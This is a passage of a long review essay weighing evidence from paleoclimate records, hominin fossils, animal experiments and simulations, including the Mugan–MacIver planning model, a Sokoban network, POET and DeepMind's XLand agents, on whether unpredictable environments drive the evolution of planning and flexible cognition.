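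The core covers roughly the past million years, and its timeline is based on 22 dated layers of volcanic ash. Fossil algae indicate how deep and salty the lake was, and ancient soils show when it dried out. Microscopic plant remains and carbon isotopes distinguish trees from grasses.

| Thousand years ago | Koora basin | Tools at Olorgesailie |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 470 | Fresh water nearly all the time | Acheulean, until about 500 |
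| 470 to 400 | A dry spell, then a shallow, salty lake | Record missing from about 500 |
| 400 to 320 | Repeated swings between lake and dry land, woods and grass | Record missing |
| 320 to 295 | Mostly open grassland | Middle Stone Age |

Before 470,000 years ago, dry spells took up only about 5 percent of the time. Between 500,000 and 300,000 years ago, the lake dried up eight times. About 85 percent of the region's mammal species were replaced between roughly 394,000 and 320,000 years ago. Very large grazers disappeared, and smaller animals that ate a wider range of plants and needed less water became more common.

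Potts and colleagues began with data on more than 150 recent hunter-gatherer societies, rather than only looking for a match between the two records. These societies tend to invest more in tools, range more widely and form more distant alliances when food is unpredictable. The changes at Olorgesailie fit this pattern.

The comparison also limits what the tools can show about agency. Recent hunter-gatherers all have modern human minds and differ in these ways because of what they have learned. If people at Olorgesailie responded to unpredictable food as recent foragers do, they may have changed their habits without evolving any new ability. Potts and colleagues allow that the new behavior may have originated elsewhere and later become established in southern Kenya.

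The order of events is also uncertain. More than half of the gap in the tool record falls before the strongest fluctuations began about 400,000 years ago, so the tools could have changed first. The 2018 paper reports that Acheulean toolmakers were already choosing their stone more carefully and getting it from farther away by 615,000 years ago, when shifts between lake and land were also becoming more frequent.

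### What matching dates can establish

Five years before the core results appeared, Potts and J. Tyler Faith, who also worked on both Olorgesailie papers, published a more general prediction in *Alternating high and low climate variability* (2015). They used regular changes in the Earth's orbit to work out when East Africa's climate should have been most variable. They identified eight such periods in the past five million years, each lasting at least 192,000 years, and found that first and last appearances of hominin lineages and technologies fell in these periods more often than expected by chance.

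The Koora core only partly supports this prediction. The climate was highly variable when the tools changed, but orbital cycles account for just 11 to 17 percent of the variation in the measures that Potts and colleagues analyzed. They attribute much of the rest to faulting, which broke the land into small basins whose lakes rose and fell sharply with any change in moisture.

Faith later became a forceful critic of arguments from timing. In *Rethinking the ecological drivers of hominin evolution* (2021), Faith, Du and colleagues point out that hominin fossils come from less than 2 percent of Africa's land area. The oldest known fossil of a species may therefore date from its arrival in a well-studied region, long after it evolved elsewhere. They also cite an estimate that the dates when hominin species arose and died out are uncertain by about half a million years on average. That is more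 than twice the minimum length of Potts and Faith's variable periods, so it is often hard to tell whether a species arose during one.

Faith and colleagues also warn against using local evidence to explain something that happened across a continent. Someone who follows a herd of zebras will see them avoid lions, but a map of Africa divided into large squares will show zebras and lions in the same places. The same problem arises in southern Kenya, where a core from the Magadi basin seems to show the region getting steadily drier over the past half million years, while the Koora core, from less than 20 kilometers away, shows it fluctuating. Someone with only one core could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the whole region.

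Their last objection is that researchers often find a match first and explain it afterwards. With grassland, drought, wet spells and instability all available as causes, nearly any climate record will match something. Faith and colleagues recommend deriving a prediction from theory before looking at the data, which Potts and colleagues partly did at Olorgesailie. But one site can't show that the prediction holds generally. Potts and colleagues note that the Acheulean ended at different times in different parts of Africa and that Middle Stone Age sites occur in many kinds of environment. They propose looking for the same sequence elsewhere.

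*Regional variability in the Acheulian to Middle Stone Age transition* (Blackwood, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) examines how the transition differed within southern Africa. *Climate seasonality and predictability during the middle stone age* (2025) treats seasonality and predictability as separate influences on toolmaking, whereas most studies of animal brains do not separate the two. It also describes how archaeologists have divided the Middle Stone Age in parts of northern and southern Africa into a succession of distinct cultures, while toolkits near the equator vary a great deal without such clear boundaries. Any climate explanation has to account for this difference, which a general rise in variability across the continent would not produce by itself.

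### Comparing many fossils with past climates

Comparing many fossils at once can avoid the weakness of single matches. The University of Arizona's *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought* (2022) describes one such comparison, in which a team led by the geologist Andrew Cohen combined lake and ocean cores into a record of environmental variability in eastern Africa over the past 3.5 million years. They found no clear relationship between variability and how often species of large mammals appeared or died out. This counts against the idea that variability generally drives the formation of new species, but a species can become more flexible without splitting in two.

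Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, tested directly whether the environment predicts brain size. They collected 166 estimates of brain size and 204 of body size from the past million years, covering Neanderthals, early *Homo sapiens* and older members of the genus. They used a climate model to estimate the temperature, rainfall and plant growth at each fossil's place and time. They measured long-term variability as the standard deviation of each of these over 10,000 years.

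Will and colleagues found that brains were smaller where rainfall had varied more, the reverse of what variability selection would predict. They suggest that groups with large brains sometimes evolved in such places but died out when food ran short, much as the expensive brain hypothesis would predict. They found no relationship between brain size and variability in temperature or plant growth.

Rainfall variability explained only about 5 percent of the variation in brain size, while the differences between the three groups of hominins explained 47 percent. Temperature predicted body size much better, adding 15 or 16 percentage points to the variation explained. Bodies were larger in colder places.

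Will and colleagues also tested their method on 1,000 artificial fossil records with a known effect built in, counting how often the analysis found it. The analysis usually missed effects of long-term variability, so the lack of a relationship with temperature or plant growth is weak evidence against Potts. The rainfall result is harder to dismiss because it runs in the opposite direction, though it appeared in only 78 percent of the samples they drew from the real data.

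The study's data may also come from the wrong period and the wrong places. Potts's hypothesis was mainly about the period from 5 million to 1 million years ago, for which Will and colleagues considered the fossils too sparse and the climate models too uncertain. If an unstable climate did produce versatile people, they could then have settled anywhere. Potts and colleagues make this point about Middle Stone Age behavior, which they expect was useful in stable habitats too. They may well be right, but then large brains in stable places would not count against the hypothesis, even though large brains in variable places would support it.

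### An energy model of brain growth

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) uses a model of energy use instead of relying on correlations. At each age, a person divides energy among growing the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy but lets the person learn skills that bring in more energy later. The model finds the growth pattern that selection would favor and predicts the resulting adult brain and body sizes.

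The effect of selection depends on what the skills are used for. A person may have to get food alone, get it with partners, compete with another individual for it, or join a group that competes with another group. González-Forero and Gardner modeled different mixtures of these challenges. The mixture that produced brains and bodies of human size was 60 percent ecological (getting food alone), 30 percent cooperative and 10 percent competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant.

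In González-Forero and Gardner's model, cooperation tended to make brains smaller, because a person with skilled partners needs fewer skills. Ecological challenges drove brain expansion, most strongly when people could keep learning difficult skills for a long time, which the researchers take as a sign of culture.

The model predicts only how large human and ape brains are, while Tomasello, who stresses competition and cooperation, is explaining how humans and apes control their behavior, so this result doesn't clearly count against him. It doesn't support Potts either, because an ecological challenge in the model need not be unpredictable. The percentages also depend on the model's assumptions about how skills bring in energy, so they don't measure how ancient people spent their time.

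A human child's brain uses so much energy that it may delay the growth of the body. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary on the model, McElreath (2018) notes that other apes do not put the brain first in this way, and that doing so leaves human children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer. McElreath concludes that large brains must have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

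In 2024 González-Forero published a version of the model in which brains expanded without direct selection for larger ones. It follows evolution over many generations and reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species, starting from one the size of an australopith. In the model, selection favored women with more mature ovarian follicles, and therefore higher fertility, later in their development. Mutations that increased the number of follicles also tended to enlarge the brain, because the same growing body produced both. This link arose only when food was hard to get and people could keep building up skills, apparently through culture.

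In this model, a demanding environment can lead to larger brains without favoring the individuals who have them, by changing which traits develop together. This doesn't imply that large brains were useless, since the brain still supplies useful skills in the model. But correlations between brain size and any feature of the environment, including its predictability, would look the same whether or not the environment favored individuals with larger brains.

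### Collaboration and cultural groups

In the last stage of Tomasello's history, humans were foraging collaboratively by perhaps half a million years ago and formed cultural groups between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. Archaeologists can date tools, animal bones and the movement of stone, but joint goals and norms leave no direct trace.

Hunting large animals is the most obvious sign of collaboration. Wooden spears found with the remains of dozens of butchered horses at Schöningen, in Germany, are among the best evidence of such hunting. Archaeologists long dated them to about 300,000 years ago, but in 2025 Jarod Hutson and colleagues revised the date to about 200,000 years ago, well after Tomasello's first step. Older hunts may have left no such evidence, so the spears show only that this kind of hunting had begun by then.

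Even a firm date would not show what the hunters were thinking. In *Response to Commentators* (2016), Tomasello describes chimpanzees hunting a monkey. Each tries to catch it, knows that the others are trying too, and knows that they will succeed only if all of them try. Tomasello doesn't think this is enough for a joint goal. But early humans who hunted horses with only this understanding might have left the same bones and spears as a group with joint goals and a sense of obligation.

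The obsidian at Olorgesailie is relevant to the second step. Potts and colleagues interpret it as a sign that connected groups were exchanging materials between 320,000 and 295,000 years ago and used symbolic communication to keep up that exchange. If they are right, people were dealing with outsiders at least 95,000 years before the earliest date Tomasello gives for cultural groups. That would be a problem for his dates more than for his theory. But a single group can also carry stone a long way, and pigment can have practical uses, so neither material proves that strangers shared conventions.

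Tomasello's theory also requires the cause to be uncertainty about other people. A lake core can show that water became unreliable, but it can't show whether partners became unreliable too. At Olorgesailie, the uncertainty came first from the land, and people may have responded by making their relationships more dependable. That would fit a theory in which unpredictable surroundings led to cooperation, but Tomasello treats companions as a source of uncertainty rather than a way to cope with it.

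### Moll's objections

Moll, in *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking* (2016), criticizes the version of this account in Tomasello's 2014 book. Moll first objects to Tomasello's use of chimpanzees as a model of the last ancestor they shared with humans. Chimpanzees have had at least six million years to evolve since then, and that ancestor may not even have walked on its knuckles as they do. Moll adds that nobody can rule out that the ancestor had an early form of shared intentionality, the ability to form joint goals and attend to things together, and that chimpanzees later lost it, as snakes lost their legs.

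If it did happen, the transition Tomasello wants to explain began before the human line did, so later pressures on early humans could not have started it. Tomasello does not address this objection in his reply. Comparisons with other apes help somewhat, because a trait all the great apes share was probably present in their common ancestor. But they can't reveal a trait that every surviving species except ours has lost.

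Moll also finds the argument circular, because it attributes ape cognition to competitive foraging and human cognition to cooperative foraging, when the difference between competing and cooperating is what needs explaining. In the book, Tomasello explains this difference by proposing that an ecological change, such as a shortage of small game, pushed early humans to cooperate. This avoids the circularity only if there is independent evidence of the change and a reason why it did not affect the ancestors of chimpanzees. The shortage also need not be unpredictable, since people have the same reason to hunt something larger together when small game is reliably scarce.

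The third objection concerns the order of events. Tomasello argues that people first came to depend on cooperation, and that this dependence then selected for new ways of thinking. Moll asks what the new thinking would have added if people were already cooperating successfully. Flexible human cooperation seems to require that kind of thinking from the start.

Tomasello replies that collaboration and the abilities that refine it developed by turns. Apes already collaborate in a limited way with the intelligence they have. When circumstances made collaboration more important, individuals who happened to be better at forming joint goals and sharing food peacefully were more successful, and their descendants made still closer collaboration possible. This answers the logical problem, because crude cooperation can come before the abilities that refine it. It also makes this transition gradual,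 like the others in his theory, with no single moment at which uncertainty could have caused a new form of control.

Whether humans have such a form at all depends partly on Moll's claim that shared intentionality changes how people approach even purely physical problems, rather than adding an extra skill to an ape's mind. Tomasello accepts the general point and says that shared intentionality affects how people think and regulate themselves in every domain. In one of Moll's tasks, a peanut lies at the bottom of a narrow tube and can be retrieved by pouring in water until it floats up. Some chimpanzees and orangutans work this out. Only 8 percent of the four-year-olds Moll tested did so unaided, and many turned to the adult in the room for advice. When the adult gave teaching cues, 67 percent succeeded. These results fit Moll's view, but four-year-olds have already spent their lives being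 taught, so the experiment can't separate the effects of evolution from those of upbringing.

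## Simulated evolution and models of planning

Researchers can't rerun human evolution with a steadier climate or more reliable partners, but they can run this kind of experiment on a simulated population. They can change one feature of the environment while keeping everything else the same, repeat the run many times, and then examine how the evolved agents make decisions. This last step is the most important for testing Tomasello's claim about transitions, because someone watching a real squirrel can't be sure that it compares two routes before it jumps, while a programmer can check whether a simulated squirrel does.

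Seth values such models because they separate an agent's behavior from the internal mechanism that produces it. He illustrates the difference with Konrad Lorenz's observations of ducks. Lorenz grouped many of a mother duck's interactions with her ducklings as parenting, but he found that quite different stimuli trigger them. Parenting is the observer's category, and nothing inside the duck has to correspond to it. By this standard, a simulation supports the claim about transitions only if the agents' internal mechanism changes, however clever their behavior looks.

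Seth also points out that the agents in every such model must start with some structure. If they can already plan, the simulation can show when planning is useful, but not how it would arise.

### Digital organisms in changing environments

Avida is a simulated world of digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. A program that performs certain logical operations gets more processing time, so it makes more copies of itself. In 2007 Jeff Clune, Charles Ofria and Robert Pennock used Avida to study how programs evolve to behave differently in different environments.

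Two kinds of flexibility evolved among the programs. Some ran the same instructions in every environment but with different results, while others ran different instructions depending on the environment. Which kind evolved depended on the problem the population faced. Both can look equally flexible from the outside, but only the second involves anything like a choice between actions.

In 2021 Alexander Lalejini and colleagues studied how flexibility, once evolved, affects later evolution. They compared flexible and inflexible populations of programs in an environment that switched between two states. Flexible programs adjusted their own behavior after each switch, while inflexible populations could adapt only through new mutations. The flexible populations evolved much as populations do in a constant environment. They changed less genetically than the inflexible ones, kept newly evolved traits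 more easily and accumulated fewer harmful mutations.

Once a population can cope with a certain kind of change, that change puts less pressure on it to evolve further. A theory in which uncertainty drives one transition after another therefore probably needs a new source of uncertainty for each transition, and Tomasello does propose a different one for each stage. Flexible populations also keep useful new traits for longer, which supports the theory because later improvements can build on those traits.

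More varied surroundings can also produce more varied behavior without any change in how an agent works. Seth describes a model by Fletcher, Zwick and Bedau in which simulated agents lived on a grid where resources were spread evenly, randomly or in smooth waves. Each agent chose its actions from a look-up table, which listed what to do for each thing it might sense. In well-adapted agents, the variety of responses came close to the amount of information in the environment, but these agents still used look-up tables.

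### Harder tasks and internal structure

Seth also describes an agent that Randall Beer evolved to center itself under falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. In 2014 Larissa Albantakis and colleagues used a similar game to ask whether harder tasks produce more elaborate internal structure. Their agents, called animats, had two sensors, two motors and four internal elements, with connections that evolved over 60,000 generations. An animat had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Because its sensors could not detect a whole block at once, it had to combine what it sensed at different moments.

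Albantakis and colleagues measured integrated information, which is roughly how much a network does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. It rose as the animats got better at the game, and rose more in tasks that required remembering a sequence of events. The mechanism itself became more elaborate, so this result passes Seth's test better than most.

However, the harder tasks were more complex but not necessarily less predictable. The animats also had a fixed number of elements, so selection could only rewire them. It might have found an easier solution if it could have changed their sensors too. Seth describes an experiment by Harvey, Husbands and Cliff in which robots had to tell triangles from squares. This seemingly difficult problem became trivial once the robots' sensors had evolved. A hard task may therefore lead to better sensors instead of a more sophisticated controller.

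### When life is too short to learn

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied a similar choice between mechanisms in neural networks with memory. They trained each network over many simulated lifetimes, much as selection shapes a species over many generations. The trained network could use its memory to learn during a lifetime, or it could behave the same way regardless of experience.

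A simple example, modeled on one of their choice problems, shows what decides between the two. Suppose an animal can eat leaves, which are worth 0, or berries, which are worth −1 on average. The value of berries is fixed within an animal's lifetime but varies between lifetimes, following a bell curve. One taste reveals that value and loses 1 on average, but if the berries turn out to be better than leaves, the animal can eat them from then on.

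| Spread in berry value between lifetimes | Average gain per later meal | Shortest life in which tasting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 237 meals |
| 1 | 0.083 | 14 meals |
| 2 | 0.396 | 4 meals |

The spread is the standard deviation of the bell curve. More uncertainty between lifetimes makes learning worthwhile in a shorter life, but uncertainty within a lifetime has the opposite effect. If the value of berries also varies from one taste to the next with a standard deviation of 1, a single taste is a poorer guide. With a spread of 1 between lifetimes, learning is then worthwhile only in a life of at least 41 meals, instead of 14.

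Lange and Sprekeler found that uncertainty, task complexity and lifespan together determined whether training produced a network that learned or one with a fixed habit. The habit could be the better strategy even when learning would have been very useful, because the network could not learn fast enough to benefit before its life ended. A very complex environment can therefore favor simple behavior. In Kozielska and Weissing's simulations, too, short-lived foragers more often lost the ability to learn. Lange and Sprekeler's networks all had a memory from the start, so training only determined how they used it.

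### Cooperation games and larger networks

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, let the size of the network itself evolve. In their simulations, populations of 50 individuals played one of two games over repeated rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 6 points if they cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 1. In the snowdrift game, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so a player does better by cooperating even with a defector.

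Each individual had a neural network that received both players' latest payoffs and gave the probability of cooperating in the next round. The network had up to ten nodes for computation and up to ten more that stored those nodes' earlier states. Mutations added and removed nodes, and every node reduced the individual's fitness. An individual with none of these nodes made the same move in every round.

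Suppose a prisoner's dilemma lasts ten rounds. A copier, which cooperates first and then repeats its opponent's last move, scores 60 against another copier, while a constant defector scores 25 against a copier. Against a constant defector, a copier scores 19 and another defector scores 20. Compared with constant defection, copying therefore gains 35 points against a copier and loses 1 against a defector. Copying scores higher on average once copiers make up about 3 percent of the population, or slightly more if their larger networks reduce fitness. But if everyone else always cooperates, a copier scores the same 60 as they do and gains nothing from its memory.

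This helps to explain why McNally and colleagues found that selection for larger networks was strongest as cooperation rose above the level expected in a single round. That level is zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 23 percent in the snowdrift game. When cooperation became common, simple individuals that always cooperated could spread. Individuals that defected or used more cunning strategies then exploited them, and the cycle began again.

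Complex strategies could also favor even more complex ones. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks was stronger when more individuals adjusted their behavior to their opponents. The same was true of the prisoner's dilemma once at least half of all moves were cooperative. Some networks learned to recognize constant defectors, and others cooperated at first and then defected. McNally and colleagues describe this as a Machiavellian arms race in which the best strategy can change from one generation to the next.

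This is fairly good support for the idea that uncertainty about companions can favor greater cognitive ability. The uncertainty was also a useful kind, since opponents differed but their past moves helped predict their next ones. However, McNally and colleagues measured the strength of selection on network size from one generation to the next. That pressure rose and fell with the cycles, so it does not imply that networks kept growing. The researchers also suggest that cooperation among close relatives could hinder the evolution of intelligence, because relatives may cooperate unconditionally.

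The networks' mechanism did not change in the way Tomasello's theory requires. A larger network could compute and remember more, but it still turned past payoffs directly into a move, without first simulating how the opponent would reply. The designers also supplied both kinds of node and the mutations that added them, so selection could affect whether the networks grew but could not add a new level of control.

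### Planning and habit in open, patchy and dense terrain

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) compares two types of prey in the same situation, one that simulates its actions before taking them and one that does not. Because of this difference, the model comes closest to the transition that Tomasello attributes to early mammals.

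Mugan and MacIver asked whether the extra time and information that animals gained by seeing farther on land would make planning worthwhile. When vertebrates started to move onto land about 380 million years ago, the distance they could see increased roughly a hundredfold. A fish often has about a second to react to a predator, while a land animal may see one coming from far away. *A short natural history of mental time travels*, a later review, similarly describes the perceptual world of fish as favoring reaction over contemplation.

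In the model, a prey animal has to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, which takes at least 14 moves. A predator starts at a random place and moves on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It chases the prey 75 percent of the time and otherwise moves at random. Obstacles block both movement and sight.

Before each move, the planning prey simulates possible sequences of its own moves and the predator's replies. It picks a move that seems likely to lead to safety, waits for the predator to move, and plans again. If it can't see the predator, it plans using a set of places where the predator might be. The best planner could simulate 5,000 states, enough to look about six moves ahead. With four directions to choose from at each move, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences of six moves. Looking 14 moves ahead would require considering about 268 million sequences.

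The habit-based prey has a set of routes on which planning prey survived. It chooses one, favoring routes that have worked well before, and follows it to the end whatever the predator does.

| Terrain | Squares blocked | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 to 5% | No clear difference between planning and habit |
| Patchy | 8 to 15% | Higher with planning (p < 0.0001) |
| Dense | 19 to 32% | No clear difference between planning and habit |

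In open terrain, the surviving prey nearly all ran along the edges, so a memorized route worked as well as a plan. Dense terrain left only one or two usable routes. Patchy terrain had many, and the best one depended on what the predator did. Planning prey hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth to stay out of sight, and lured the predator away from the route to safety.

The planner's advantage also required long sight. When Mugan and MacIver limited its sight to between one and five squares in the patchy environments with the most varied escape routes, the planner survived no more often than habit-based prey with unlimited sight. It often lost track of the predator and had to guess the predator's position when planning.

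Mugan and MacIver also simulated prey that followed a habit in sheltered areas and began to plan when about to move into the open. In patchy terrain, these prey survived about as often as prey that planned throughout. An earlier version of the study, *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2019), reports that such prey relied on habit 75 to 85 percent of the time, with survival only 9 percent lower than under constant planning. This makes the evolution of planning somewhat more plausible, because an animal could benefit from it without the effort of planning at every step.

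### What the planning model leaves out

The predator followed the same partly random rule in every terrain, so it was no more erratic in the patchy environments. Those environments gave the prey more ways to use what it could see of the predator's movements. This agrees with the models of cue use, in which flexible behavior helps only with uncertainty that an animal can reduce. It also means that stable surroundings can favor planning. A mixture of trees and grass might last for millions of years and favor planners in every generation. In Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020), MacIver says that human ancestors seem to have moved into such landscapes. Even if they did, this would not support Potts's argument about habitats that keep changing.

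The comparison also somewhat understates what habit can do. An animal acting from habit can usually still swerve when a predator does, but the simulated habit-based prey ignored the predator once it had chosen a route. Mugan and MacIver designed it this way to give both kinds of prey the same initial knowledge and isolate the effect of responding to new events. This design leaves out intermediate strategies, such as always moving to the nearest square the predator can't see. Like Simon's ant on the beach, prey following this one simple rule might take complicated routes and hide behind obstacles. The results therefore show clearly that prey in patchy terrain should respond to the predator, but less clearly that it needs to plan.

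Nothing evolves in this model either. Mugan and MacIver gave the prey a planner, a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator behaves. Their simulation estimates how much planning improves survival, but it leaves out the energy needed to maintain a brain that could do all this. That energy could be large, because the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead.

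Reptiles are a problem for the hypothesis because many live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence of planning in reptiles than in mammals and birds. The energy needed to maintain a brain may explain this difference. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may also require a large brain and the faster neural processing of warm-blooded animals. If so, the right environment is not enough for planning to evolve. They also think planning probably began in a calmer setting, where an early mammal might have used smell to find its way around a stationary threat such as a predator's den. Fast-moving encounters with visible predators would then have improved this existing ability.

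### Mice and a robot predator

Lai, Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity*, put live mice in a similar situation. The mice had to cross an arena 2.34 meters wide to get water while a robot searched for them. If the robot came close enough, it blasted them with air. Eight mice crossed an arena with obstacles arranged as in the patchy simulations, and two crossed an open one.

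With the robot present, mice in the open arena ran fast along the walls, as the simulated prey had done. Mice in the arena with obstacles slowed down, stopped more often and varied their routes. When the researchers removed the robot, these mice largely returned to two routes along the walls. Varied behavior therefore required both the obstacles and the threat, much as the model would suggest.

All eight mice in the arena with obstacles also "peeked" at the robot from behind obstacles and "baited" it, waiting for it to approach before running past. This looks like planning, but Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a mouse might produce the same path by freezing when it sees the robot and then fleeing as the robot gets near. The robot was also only about a third as fast as the mice, whereas the simulated predator was faster than its prey.

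The same laboratory had already tried to build a planning program that performed as well as mice. In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*, Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022) recorded 230 runs by two mice, which avoided the air blast in 86 percent of them. In simulation, a standard planner had to examine 175,000 branches of possible futures before each move to do as well as the mice. At a mouse's speed, it would have had only about 150 milliseconds for each search.

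A second planner needed only about 100 branches because it limited its search to routes between places where the terrain changes from sheltered to open. It was fast enough to control an agent against the real robot, and the agent performed comparably to the mice. If animals do something similar, better planning might come from a better map of where decisions matter, with little increase in computing power.

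*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) shows that similar success rates are weak evidence of a similar mechanism. The researchers trained agents in a simulation of the same arena using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The agents succeeded about 80 percent of the time and the mice 86 percent. But the mice visited 77 percent of the arena, often kept to the walls and waited near the entrance. The agents visited 21 percent and headed straight for the goal, even when this took them dangerously close to the predator.

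These agents planned by learning a model of the arena and using it to look ahead, but they behaved less cautiously than the mice. Han and colleagues made them more cautious by exaggerating the penalty for being caught and discouraging actions with uncertain results. This raised the overlap between the places the agents and mice visited from 21 to 86 percent. Caution and waiting might therefore come from how an animal weighs danger, so they are poor evidence that it plans.

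Brain recordings could provide better evidence. *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach* reports that the hippocampus, a region involved in navigation, represents both kinds of place in rats that had to pass a robot to reach food. That suggests rats can think about a danger before they reach it. But the rats moved along a short track, so the study can't show whether patchy cover makes such activity more useful.

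### Planning without a built-in planner

A better test of whether an environment can produce planning would start with agents that have no planner. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues reported an experiment close to this, using a neural network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

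Bush and colleagues nevertheless found that the network's internal activity represented where it would later move and push the boxes. The network formed and revised these plans before acting on them, and when the researchers altered the plans, its moves changed accordingly. This meets Seth's standard because the evidence comes from the mechanism as well as the behavior. However, the designers had built a network that could process each position several times before moving, which gave it time to plan.

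Sokoban is predictable, since the same push in the same position always has the same result. But each puzzle is different, so no memorized sequence of moves will solve them all, and a bad push can be impossible to undo. Planning seems to have developed because the network was repeatedly given new puzzles in which mistakes could be permanent, even though the results of its actions were never uncertain.

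## Training AI agents in varied environments

The Sokoban network apparently learned to plan because it kept encountering new puzzles. AI researchers have tried the same approach on a much larger scale, training agents in thousands or even billions of environments so that they can handle unfamiliar ones. In these experiments, researchers can vary the number of environments while keeping the agent and the amount of training the same.

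### Variety that an agent can learn from

Training in more environments is useful only if something an agent learns in one helps it in the next. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar condition to define open-endedness. It defines a process as open-ended if it keeps producing things, such as aircraft designs, tasks or successive versions of an agent, that are novel and learnable to an observer.

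Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The process is novel if, for every future item, some later item has a larger expected error for an observer who has still seen only the first t items. It is learnable if the expected error for any given item falls as the observer sees more of the items before it.

A television showing random static fails the first condition because an observer soon learns the statistics of static, and later static is no more surprising. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, each kind is a surprise, but the earlier kinds don't help to predict the next one, so the process fails the second condition. Extreme unpredictability therefore does not make a process open-ended, just as an unpredictable pond does not favor a flexible larva unless the water carries a useful scent.

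Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs would not be open-ended to a mouse, which could learn nothing from them, or to an alien who already knew all about flight and would find nothing new in them. A system can also be open-ended without having general ability. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones, but it could only play Go.

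### Human origins as a guide for designers

In *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020) propose using hypotheses about human evolution to decide which environments to build. They argue that nobody has enough computing power to try every possible environment, and that human evolution proves at least one set of conditions can produce an open-ended range of skills. In their framework, an unstable climate changes the food supply and the danger from predators. These changes affect how individuals adapt and how groups compete or cooperate, and the resulting behavior alters the environment again.

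Nisioti and Moulin-Frier compare evolution and learning to the two loops of meta-reinforcement learning, which aims to produce a good learner. In the inner loop, an agent learns to deal with one environment, as an animal does during its life. The outer loop adjusts the learner so that it does well across many environments, much as evolution shapes a species. They recommend treating the environment's rate of change as an important setting. The environment should change enough between generations to make adaptability useful, but stay similar enough for some innate behavior to remain useful too.

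This is close to Stephens's argument about when animals should learn. The framework also relies on the idea that a variable climate drove human evolution, for which the fossil evidence is mixed. Even if that idea is wrong, the framework could still be a good way to train agents, and its success would not show that our ancestors evolved that way. In *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, Eppe and Oudeyer (2021) put more emphasis on a constantly changing social and cultural environment, which they say AI research has largely neglected.

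Tomasello's 2025 proposal starts with the agent rather than its environment. He suggests that AI researchers who want more human-like systems should study the series of "qualitatively distinct" architectures that evolved on the line to humans. The last is shared agency, which people coordinate through language. A designer could follow this advice by building each level of control into an agent by hand. That would test whether the levels are useful, but only an agent that developed them in response to its environment would provide evidence about what caused them.

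### Programs that generate their own tasks

In 2019 Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced POET, a program that creates obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. It begins with an easy course and makes copies with small changes, such as wider gaps or taller stumps. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers, and it favors courses that differ from those it already has.

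Each course has its own walker, controlled by a neural network. POET improves the network by trying many small random changes and moving toward those that score better. It also periodically tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a walker if another does better. Walkers trained from the start on some of the hardest courses failed to cross them, although POET had produced walkers that could. Skills that helped on one course had evidently prepared walkers for another. But POET matches each walker to a course, so the variety of courses mainly produces specialists.

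DeepMind's XLand (2021) aimed to produce a single agent that could handle many tasks. It combines three-dimensional worlds with simple goals, such as moving one object near another or staying out of an opponent's sight. The program proposed new tasks during training and kept those on which the agent succeeded sometimes but not reliably. The final agents had trained on about 3.4 million tasks in 4,000 worlds. On unfamiliar tasks, they often moved objects around until they reached a state that earned a reward, then stayed there.

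In 2023, DeepMind introduced the Adaptive Agent, which trained in a version of XLand that added hidden rules. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched, and the agent had to find out which objects did this. According to Hughes and colleagues, this version had 25 billion possible tasks, and training prioritized those the agent was likely to learn most from.

The agent got several attempts at each task. The world reset after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory. DeepMind then tested the agent on new tasks with the connection strengths in its network fixed, so any improvement had to come from what it remembered. The agent tried combinations of objects in its first attempts and, once it found one that worked, went straight to it in later attempts. On hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did.

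DeepMind also trained agents on a smaller set of about 200 million tasks, and they adapted less well to new tasks than agents trained on the full set. This is good evidence that variety helps even when agents already have a very large number of tasks. Choosing tasks of the right difficulty also produced better results than drawing them at random, so variety was not the only factor.

The hidden rules differed between tasks but stayed the same across attempts at each task. Stephens expects natural selection to favor learning under these conditions, and they did produce an agent that learned. The result supports the modest claim that uncertainty favors flexible behavior, as long as experience is a good guide. It is weaker evidence of a new form of control, because DeepMind had given the network a large memory and the agent's behavior alone can't show whether it imagined the results of a combination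 before trying it.

Variety also had diminishing returns. Hughes and colleagues report that the agent's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training because the richness of the tasks and the size of the network were limited.

### More environments for language models

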